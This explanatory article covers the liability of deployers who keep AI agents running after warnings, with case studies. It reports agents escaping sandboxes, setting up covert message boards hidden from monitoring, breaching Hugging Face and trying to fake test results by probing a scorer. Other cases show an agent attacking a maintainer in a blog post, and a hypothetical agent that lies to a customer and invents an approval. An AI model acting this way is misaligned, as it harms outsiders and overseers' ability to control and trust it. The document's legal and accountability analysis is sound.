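# Responsibility of deployers who keep running an AI agent after warning signs

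## Who is the deployer of an AI agent, and what counts as a warning sign?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software, screen job applicants and pay bills. Agents also break the law, their instructions or the limits that someone set for them, and sometimes harm outsiders. If a business finds out and leaves the agent on instead of switching it off, and the agent does wrong again, courts have to decide whether the business is responsible for the second wrong as if its own staff had done it. Moral philosophers face the same question. It arose before software, as employers, dog owners and car makers have all had to answer for carrying on after a warning.

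### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot produces text that a person decides how to use. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models, the text-producing systems inside most agents, to copilots, and agents to autopilots. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if it could do most of a task without continuous input from a person, break a broad goal into steps with at least three tool uses on its own, change things outside the chat window, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Words such as "lied" or "cheated", when applied to an agent, are shorthand for what it did and imply nothing about a mind.

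Suppose a small firm that sells building materials runs an agent that reads its email, matches suppliers' invoices to orders, pays them, and collects customers' debts by direct debit. Similar products exist. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes finance agents that extract the data from an invoice, check it against the purchase order, route it for approval and trigger the payment. On some business platforms, an incoming email is enough to start an agent, and no person is involved while it works. One morning the firm's agent takes £3,000 from a customer who owes nothing. The customer protests by email, and the agent falsely replies that a manager has checked the debt.

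Several parties were involved in that debit. The developer is the organisation that built the underlying model. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent and has the power to stop it, in this case the firm. Often a software company between them sells the product that turns a general model into an office agent. An individual user only gives the agent tasks or deals with it. A clerk at the firm, for example, can cancel her own request but has no say in whether the firm keeps using the agent. One person can be both user and deployer, such as a freelancer who installs an agent on her laptop and connects it to her bank account.

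This layering makes blame hard to place. A business customer cannot inspect the model, as Staufer and colleagues point out, and the platform that sold the agent cannot foresee every use. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a plain-language companion to the survey, concludes that no single entity bears clear responsibility. That is a fair account of why an agent failed, but a much less fair account of why it was still running the next day, because somebody had the power to turn it off.

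A deployer may not be able to stop just one agent, though. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option, and some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once. On such a platform, the building-materials firm might have to stop payroll as well to stop the bad debits.

### When the developer runs its own agent

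A company that tests its own agent in-house is both its developer and its deployer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got round the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called the model chiefly responsible a research prototype never intended for release, and CyberScoop reported that only a small number of staff used it. Although the model had no customers, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists OpenAI as both the alleged deployer and the alleged developer.

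It is sensible to treat OpenAI as the deployer, because it chose the task, ran the models with reduced safeguards and could end the test. The fact that the intrusion came from an experiment did not make Hugging Face any better off.

Under *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. A private person whose agent books holidays therefore falls outside the definition, although she runs the agent and can stop it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the definition. "Agent" is not a legal term in the Act. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats agents as ordinary AI systems for this purpose and describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary.

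Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Whether a company that uses its own unreleased system is a deployer is an open question, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, presents arguments on both sides. The definition of a deployer does not limit the kind of use, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, which suggests that such a company is a deployer. The exclusions for testing and for systems used only for scientific research suggest that it is not. Pistillo reconciles these arguments by treating everyday internal use as covered, and pure research and earlier testing as excluded.

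On that reading, the tests that led to Hugging Face were probably outside the Act, at least as planned. It is less clear whether the Act applies when a laboratory test gets out by itself. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which fits a planned trial much better than an escape. Ordinary negligence and criminal law have no general exemption for experiments, which is a good reason to use "deployer" in the wider sense, for whoever runs the agent and can stop it.

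### The ladder of mental states

Much of the law of responsibility depends on a person's state of mind. When the case involves software, that means the state of mind of the people who run it. The best-known scale of mental states is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have borrowed from. The scale has four levels, and the owner of the building-materials firm could fit any of them.

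- **Negligence.** She is unaware of a risk that she should have noticed. She gave the agent direct-debit powers, set no limit and never looked at a statement. The Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care before this becomes criminal, whereas ordinary carelessness is usually enough in a civil claim for compensation.
- **Recklessness.** She is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. She has seen two wrongful debits, realises that more may follow, and leaves the agent on because the tax year is ending. If an offence names no mental state, the Code makes this rung sufficient.
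- **Knowledge.** She is aware of a fact, or practically certain of a result. The agent has queued forty debits for Friday from a list she knows to be wrong, and on Thursday evening she goes home.
- **Intent**, which the Code calls purpose. She wants the customers' money and leaves the agent on to get it.

Proof of a more culpable mental state also proves the less culpable ones, so proof of knowledge also proves recklessness. Awareness that a fact is highly probable counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes otherwise. Courts reach a similar result through willful blindness, which means believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Lawyers also distinguish actual knowledge, which is awareness of a fact, from constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who should have found out. Constructive knowledge is closer to negligence than to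 actual knowledge.

When a deployer has had a warning, the dispute will usually be about whether she acted knowingly or recklessly. She may know what the agent has already done, but she knows only that there is a risk it will do it again, unless something makes a repeat practically certain.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for AI, compares two American prosecutions that show how much warnings can matter. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire, alleging that executives knew of the design flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted. In *People v. Knoller*, a woman kept two large dogs through about 30 incidents of biting, lunging and lost control, ignored advice to muzzle them, and admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. They killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder,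 and on appeal the California Supreme Court held that the charge required awareness of endangering another person's life. Two cases are a weak basis for a rule, but about 30 incidents with the same two dogs in one woman's care are much harder to explain away than a flaw that executives knew about from documents.

Knoller also acted, by walking the dogs through the building. An owner who merely fails to shut down an agent may say that she did nothing. Under the Code, an omission is criminal only if the offence itself says so or the law imposes a duty to act. The prosecutor will likely answer that the agent runs only because the firm keeps paying for it and giving it access to the bank. That answer looks strong when an office agent works on the firm's own accounts every day.

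### Answering for oneself and answering for another

If a clerk had taken the £3,000, the customer could sue the firm on two grounds. One is the firm's own fault, which Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, divide under US law into negligent selection (hiring someone without proper checks) and negligent supervision (failing to monitor or control them). The other is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for what an employee did within the job, however careful the employer was.

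Software fits the second ground badly. Kolt quotes the leading summary of US agency law, which defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and a program cannot agree to anything. Gabison and Xian note that many scholars would therefore treat AI failures as defective products and hold the suppliers liable however careful they were. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks that the existing law of civil wrongs is mostly adequate and needs only targeted changes, with developers and deployers assessed separately.

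Warnings matter mainly to claims of negligent supervision, because what counts as reasonable supervision depends on what the supervisor has heard, and every complaint raises the standard. A vicariously liable employer pays whether or not anybody warned it. A customer suing for negligent supervision also doesn't need to establish that an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense.

Criminal law similarly distinguishes between committing an offence and helping someone else commit one, and a helper is normally liable only if they intended the crime to succeed. US prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 over shipments for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that it continued after warnings from two federal agencies and Congress. They dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security concludes from the case that knowledge plus indifference is generally not enough to make a helper liable. With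 an AI agent, there may be no human offender to help, so a prosecutor would have to build the case on the deployer's own conduct.

### Warning signs, from weak to strong

A warning sign is information a deployer receives that their agent has misbehaved or is likely to. Warning signs range from the weakest, evidence only that agents of this type sometimes misbehave, to the strongest, evidence that the deployer's own agent has misbehaved in their office despite their attempt to prevent it.

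Suppose the developer publishes a **failure rate**, reporting that the model made unauthorised payments in one test run out of a hundred. The owner now knows that the risk is real and roughly how large it was in testing. She does not know whether the figure holds with her tools and instructions, or which of Friday's payments will be unauthorised. Many deployers don't have even this information. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and only four came with a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

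A **near miss** is a warning sign about the deployer's own agent. For example, the agent tries to debit £30,000 from a customer who owes nothing, and the bank blocks it. No money is lost, but the incident shows that the agent will attempt such a debit in the deployer's office. The bank's limit stopped this one, but it might not stop one for £3,000.

An **outside complaint** can arrive before the deployer has noticed anything, since customers may spot a problem on their own bank statements. However, complainants may be mistaken, and they may not know whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. According to the same article, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July,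 and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents had carried out the breach. The office agent poses a further problem because it runs the inbox, so it is the first to read any complaint about itself.

An **internal alert**, from monitoring software or a member of staff, gives the deployer a time, a record and a named system, but the deployer still has to work out whether the alarm is false and how serious the matter is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which OpenAI's responders traced to the company's agents. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Because such an alert requires particular people to make a decision at a particular time, it is valuable evidence later about who knew what. Deployers cannot count on getting one, since 12 of the 30 surveyed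 products offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the customer hit a usage limit.

**Confirmed harm** leaves no dispute about what happened. The bank records show that the £3,000 was taken, and the ledger shows no debt. The cause and the number of other customers affected may still be unknown. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" category applies only at this stage, to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss does not qualify, and one wrongful debit probably would not either.

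Another warning sign is a **repeat after a fix**. Suppose the owner instructs the agent never to debit a customer without a manager's approval, and a week later it debits another customer and records an approval that nobody gave. She has learned that her diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, and she has lost her best reason to believe that the next fix will hold. Whether this is the same fault or a new one depends on how it is described. For example, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and Fortune reported that the main part of the attack began on 8 July. The second event may be new if it is described narrowly, as one particular weakness, but it is a repeat if it is described as agents leaving the space meant to contain them. Deployers will tend to prefer the narrow description, and injured outsiders the broad one.

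This order ranks warning signs by the strength of the evidence, but higher stakes can make a weaker sign more urgent. A near miss with a hospital's drug orders needs a stronger response than a confirmed £40 overcharge. A detailed complaint can also be better evidence than an alert from a monitor that goes off all day.

Suppose, finally, that the owner has received two complaints and one alert, a repair has failed, and the agent is still running. A court, or anyone else judging her, has to ask three questions. The first is what she knew, and whether that includes the emails that the agent answered before any person saw them. The second is whether leaving the agent on was a choice to accept what it did, since she may have hated the debits and been looking for a replacement. The third is how closely she should have watched the agent and when she should have turned it off, whatever she knew or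 wanted.

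## What happened when operators kept going after warnings?

In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI faced much the same choice as the owner of the building-materials firm. Agents in OpenAI's tests exceeded their limits and people noticed, but the tests continued until the agents had broken into another company. This is the best-documented case so far of a deployer keeping agents running after a warning.

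Most of the evidence comes from two documents published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report lists events to the minute. Three researchers produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026): two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, and worked from about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigation's scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident.

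METR's work is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did. Evidence of what the staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which faces lawsuits and, as Axios reported, a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. Some outsiders distrust METR's work too. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who objects that groups such as METR rely on a company's goodwill for access. METR admits that it did not want to discourage companies from taking part in future investigations and that this affected some of its drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

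### Why the usual safeguards were off

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it left out the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents could fetch software from Artifactory, a program that served as an internal store and was connected to the internet.

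The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI gave the agents very large budgets to work on them. It later found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox.

Leaving out the filters was reasonable, because a model that refuses to attempt a break-in doesn't show the tester what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. But leaving them out had a large downside. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

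OpenAI already had software that checked its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. Monitoring an agent need not lower its score, so the need for an accurate measurement does not explain why nobody was watching. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has improved that monitoring since then, so the estimate may overstate what the version available in June would have caught.

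### Three decisions to carry on

The trouble began in training, weeks before the tests. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the software store, asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that were supposed to be working separately. By 26 May agents had found a way through the store to the internet, partly by using what others had posted. OpenAI says that around that date an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. Training continued, and OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or what it decided.

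Continuing lost time and also risked teaching the models to cheat, because OpenAI trains them by rewarding results, even when a model gets them by cheating. The programmer Simon Willison dates the start of training for a new "highly persistent" model to 11 June, about two weeks after the team's observation. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up a new message board in July had trained while the old one was open.

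On Saturday 27 June, an alert flagged a program that was scanning the internal network for ways in. On-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents and worked out that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and to get into the network, but they let the test continue. They do not seem to have known that agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before, since OpenAI describes its responders finding evidence of that only on 5 July.

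OpenAI has given no reason for the advice to continue. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so their attempts may have looked like a normal part of the test. That would help explain the decision, but it would still be hard to defend because the agents were probing the company's own network, not the test targets.

Over the following week the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July, a public holiday in the United States. The alert came on 5 July, and WIRED noted that OpenAI had not explained the delay. This time the response was much stronger. Staff found an unauthorised account, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They blocked the flaw that had given the agents control and told the software's maker about it. They also rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July.

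The repair soon failed. The earliest restarted run in METR's collection began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's log shows agents back on the internet roughly three hours later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Within a day they also had a new message board.

OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the first board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a post that WIRED quotes, "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". On that account, the leaders competently fixed what they believed was a software flaw, without knowing that hundreds of agents could teach one another the next way around a fix.

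### Who knew what

OpenAI has not said whether the people who decided on 27 June to let the test continue knew about the May observations, and this is the most important gap in the record. If they knew, this was the second sighting in about a month, and their decision starts to look like recklessness, provided that they also recognised a serious risk to somebody. If they did not know, they were judging an odd event by itself, and much of the fault lies with whoever should have told them.

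OpenAI's statement has a similar gap for July. It covers the leaders of the response but not the responders under them, some of whom may have handled the 27 June alert. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. That may be why on-call staff made the June decision, but OpenAI does not discuss it.

Senior managers may have had a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times story from 29 September. According to the story, two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

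Marcus is a long-standing critic of the industry and the employees are anonymous, but the newspaper's reporters had seen the emails. If the story is right, executives had heard about the same gap that later hid the attack and, unlike a weekend responder, had the money and authority to close it. The emails were about testing in general, not a particular agent, so they are weaker evidence that anyone expected a break-in.

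OpenAI may have had another warning sign from outside the company. Nolan reports that its agents spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits and swapped tips on cheating in tests. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI, and the independent researchers who studied the site inferred that the company's staff had noticed and shut the agents down.

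OpenAI confirmed the episode only in September, after Reuters had reported it, and did not say when it had found out. If staff switched off the wiki agents before 7 July, somebody at OpenAI already knew that its agents built message boards and had treated this as a reason to stop. If they found out in August, the wiki is irrelevant to the earlier decisions.

More information may come out. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter about their dismissals, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

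### The attack and its discovery

About 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, and METR counts roughly 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

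METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off faked solutions as real. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat. The attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those directing the others. METR could not establish why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point, but there is no sign that anyone there did so to end the attack.

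Agents then kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until Sunday 19 July. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI publicly admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July.

Switching everything off took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and stopped that too. A deployer may be less able to stop an agent completely than it appears, even when the deployer also built the model.

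### Where the accounts conflict

The published dates for the restart differ by a day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the software store was running again early on 6 July and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the timeline in OpenAI's shorter summary lists the rebuilt store under 8 July. METR dates the approval to restart to 7 July and, in another passage, the start of the experiments to 8 July. The tests very likely resumed on 7 July, because agents working on the restarted tests had reached the internet by 12:06 a.m. on 8 July.

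The length of the attack depends on what one counts. Hugging Face first described automated activity "over a weekend", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) dated the start to 9 July. Dubach relays Hugging Face's later, fuller timeline, which dates the first action the company could recover to 9 July, the entry into its main systems to 11 July and the end of the attack to 13 July.

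These versions are compatible. The agents were inside Hugging Face for a little over two days, after about two days of preparation elsewhere. The period from the restart on 7 July to the shutdown on 19 July is more relevant for judging OpenAI, because throughout those 12 days its agents were breaking their limits and the company could have stopped them.

A more serious conflict concerns how OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face's servers. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote, directly after describing the attack, that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the later technical report, the alert on 19 July was about intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. The link came on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company,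 which recognised some of them from its own investigation. By then Hugging Face had already detected the attack, stopped it and told the public. The first statement did credit Hugging Face with stopping the activity, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had spotted the attack by itself.

OpenAI judged its own response differently in two documents published the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote that they "should have" done so. By writing "could have", OpenAI concedes only that an earlier response was possible. By writing "should have", it comes much closer to admitting that its response fell short of a standard, which a negligence claim must establish. OpenAI qualifies both statements by mentioning hindsight, which is fair for the May sighting,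 when agents had left each other notes and nobody outside had been hurt. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for 27 June, because by then the responders had identified the message board, the network probing and the test responsible.

### One person who left an agent running

At OpenAI, knowledge was scattered among teams, but in another case from 2026 one person ran the agent and could see everything it published. In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, turned down a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human to answer for each contribution. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post that attacked him by name, accused him of prejudice and guessed at his motives. Shambaugh described this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and several later posts.

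The agent soon published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh worked out from the agent's public activity that it had written the attack about eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. That pattern suggests that no person was typing for it, but someone could still have given it an order and then left it alone.

The deployer came forward anonymously about a week later and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. The deployer had supervised the agent mostly through very short replies, and told it to behave more professionally after the bad reaction. The agent's standing instructions, which the deployer also released, included a line not to back down when it was right.

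Shambaugh noted that the deployer's statement gave no reason for leaving the agent running for six days after the attack. Nobody has been able to verify the rest of the statement, and it is weak evidence because its anonymous author has a reason to play down their part. The agent's public activity does confirm the six days, however. The deployer responded to the criticism, so they knew about the attack for at least part of that time. They had no colleagues to consult and no product deadline to meet, and they chose to give the agent a mild reprimand and leave it on.

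### A false tip that took two months to find

In July 2026, an Anthropic agent running on the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, a delay that the police called unacceptable. Anthropic described the episode in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It judged the overall impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

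Nobody at Anthropic had seen this particular warning during those two months, so the company was not knowingly continuing despite it. Once staff knew, they shut off a whole category of activity, even though the incident had done little damage. OpenAI's on-call staff had let a single test continue in June.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Anthropic made its decision after the Hugging Face breach had shown the industry what a test could lead to. Anthropic also had stronger warnings of its own. Axios reported in August that Anthropic, like Meta, had already disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. A critic could ask why live internet access continued after those disclosures.

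### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Warnings can also arrive in time and go unread. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 through a trading program that did not use AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, set out the facts in a 2013 order.

Shortly before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still held a function the firm had stopped using years earlier. The new orders carried a signal that happened to switch the old function on, and it kept sending orders to the market without detecting that it had already filled them.

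On the morning of the loss, before trading opened at 9:30, Knight's computers sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that referred to the error. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and staff did not usually read as they came in. Once the losses started, staff had no written procedure and tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. That set off the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse.

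Knight had also had an earlier and much more visible warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on data left over from a test. The firm fixed that system but, according to the Commission, did not consider whether its controls would catch mistaken orders from any other system. OpenAI's staff made a similar repair in July 2026, when they closed one route out of the sandbox and restarted the tests with others still open.

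### What four cases can support

These four deployers differed in size, motive and how much they knew, but in each case the program kept running unless somebody decided to stop it. An unsure responder, a busy manager and a curious hobbyist could all let it continue by doing nothing. As far as the published accounts show, none of the four had decided in advance what would make them stop the program. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for when to stop, which covers its most severe alerts.

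At OpenAI and Knight, warnings reached the organisation but not the people who could have made best use of them. This explains part of what happened there, but it cannot explain the MJ Rathbun case. Better communication would help some deployers, but not one who receives the warnings and is content to continue.

Four cases are too few to support a general rule, and all four are known because something went wrong and somebody published the details. Nobody has counted the tests that staff left running after a similar alert and that ended without trouble, so it is impossible to say how often carrying on leads to harm or how unusual the decision of 27 June was. OpenAI has not released figures on how often its responders saw such alerts or how many were harmless. If they saw several a week and nearly all were harmless, their advice would look much more reasonable than it does when this case is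 considered alone.

The cases also cannot prove that stopping would have prevented the later harm. If OpenAI had ended the test on 27 June, it would still have had a model trained with the message board open, and the July attack came from fresh runs. Stopping would have helped only if someone had used the time to find out what the agents had been doing. OpenAI did pause its tests for two days from 5 July, but the people in charge never learned about the board.

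## What does willful blindness require in case law?

OpenAI's leaders say they did not know about the agents' message board when the tests resumed in July. Ignorance is a defence wherever the law requires knowledge, as many criminal statutes do. But under the exception for willful blindness, courts treat a person who strongly believed something and deliberately avoided confirming it as if they had known.

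Just Security lists willful blindness among the ways prosecutors could prove a defendant's state of mind in generative AI cases. The leading cases concern a smuggler's car, a bookmaker's landlord, a deep fryer and a burning ship. A customer who sues the building-materials firm for negligence doesn't need the doctrine, because she only has to prove that the owner took too little care.

### A car with a secret compartment

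The best-known American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the boot and the back seat. By his account, a stranger called Ray approached him and a friend in a Tijuana bar, offered to sell them marijuana, and then offered $100 to anyone who would drive the car north. The friend refused because it didn't sound right to him, but Jewell accepted.

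A federal agent testified that Jewell admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in the car. Jewell had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the boot, found nothing, and assumed that the border officers would find nothing either. He had noticed an odd gap in the boot but had not investigated it.

The statutes applied only to people who acted "knowingly". The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if Jewell was unaware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Nine of the 13 appeal judges upheld the conviction. They reasoned that deliberate ignorance deserves as much blame as knowledge, and that people ordinarily claim to "know" things they are not certain of. They also worried that drug traffickers would otherwise make sure their couriers never knew what they were carrying.

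Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell, but thought the judge had given this jury the wrong test. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico who decides not to open a gift-wrapped package from his mother until he gets home. In Kennedy's view, the child is innocent unless he realises that the package very probably contains drugs. Kennedy therefore thought the judge should have told the jury that Jewell must have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, and that it must acquit him if he actually believed the car was clean. More broadly, Kennedy objected that a person who is truly ignorant of a fact does not know it, even if the ignorance is unreasonable.

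Kennedy was outvoted, but the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now contains both of his safeguards. It also rules out conviction for mere carelessness or foolishness.

### Facts that exist and results that may follow

Both sides in Jewell's case relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code. Under that section, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. The section does not require the person to have avoided learning the truth.

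The Model Penal Code's willful blindness rule applies only to existing facts. In a comment that the Ninth Circuit quoted, its drafters explained that the rule does not cover the results of a defendant's conduct, which are still in the future when he acts. For results, the Code requires him to be practically certain that his conduct will cause them.

If the owner of the building-materials firm thinks it highly probable that her agent has been taking money from people who owe nothing, the Code treats her as knowing that it has. The rule does not treat her as knowing about a debit that is only likely to happen next Friday, so a case over that debit will usually be about recklessness.

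### The landlord who never drove past

Courts then had to decide how much a person must do to avoid the truth. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), a gambler named Janis rented a house in a Chicago suburb to a bookmaker, who said it was for a recently divorced friend. For eight months a gambling ring used the house to take illegal bets by telephone. The ring leader's aide often paid the rent, and Janis knew who the aide worked for.

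The trial judge gave the jury an "ostrich instruction", which allowed it to infer knowledge from strong suspicion and indifference to the truth. The appeal court, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, held that giving this instruction was a mistake and that Janis should have a new trial. In popular belief, an ostrich buries its head so that it will not see, which goes further than failing to follow up a suspicion.

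Prosecutors pointed out that the house was a short way down a side street off Janis's daily route to work, so he could easily have driven past it. Posner thought this showed only a lack of curiosity. The instruction would have been proper if the house had stood on the main road and Janis had changed his route for fear of what he might see.

Posner accepted that avoidance can also be purely mental, when someone cuts off normal curiosity by an effort of will. His example was an earlier defendant who resolutely refused to find out whether some Scotch was stolen. The idea is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because other people can't easily distinguish an effort of will from laziness. A prosecutor will usually need evidence such as an email, a remark or a change of habit to tell them apart.

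### The copied fryer

The Supreme Court set out the modern American test for willful blindness in the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, full text on FindLaw). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, wanted to make a similar fryer for the American company Sunbeam. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad.

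Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied the design from SEB. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer did not infringe any of the patents he had found. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent. The Court held that this claim requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, and that willful blindness satisfies this requirement.

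Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, set two conditions:

1. A willfully blind person has to "subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists".
2. That person also has to "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

The belief condition excludes negligence, because a negligent person should have noticed the risk but did not. It also excludes much recklessness, which requires awareness only of a substantial and unjustified risk, and such a risk can fall well short of a high probability. The Court put no number on "high probability", but the owner is not willfully blind when she thinks a customer's complaint has a one-in-five chance of being right, even if she refuses to look into it. She may still be reckless if she leaves the agent on.

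The avoidance condition excludes the remaining cases of recklessness, in which a person accepts a risk without avoiding evidence of it. For example, a deployer who thinks it 90% likely that the agent is overcharging customers, and keeps running it without checking or avoiding the evidence, meets only the belief condition.

Alito rejected the lower court's test, under which deliberately disregarding a known risk was enough. He reasoned that awareness of a risk was too weak a belief, and that "deliberate indifference" did not require any active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha lost anyway because the evidence satisfied the stricter test. Its chief executive held numerous US patents and knew that products made for sale overseas usually lack US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to claim plausible deniability later.

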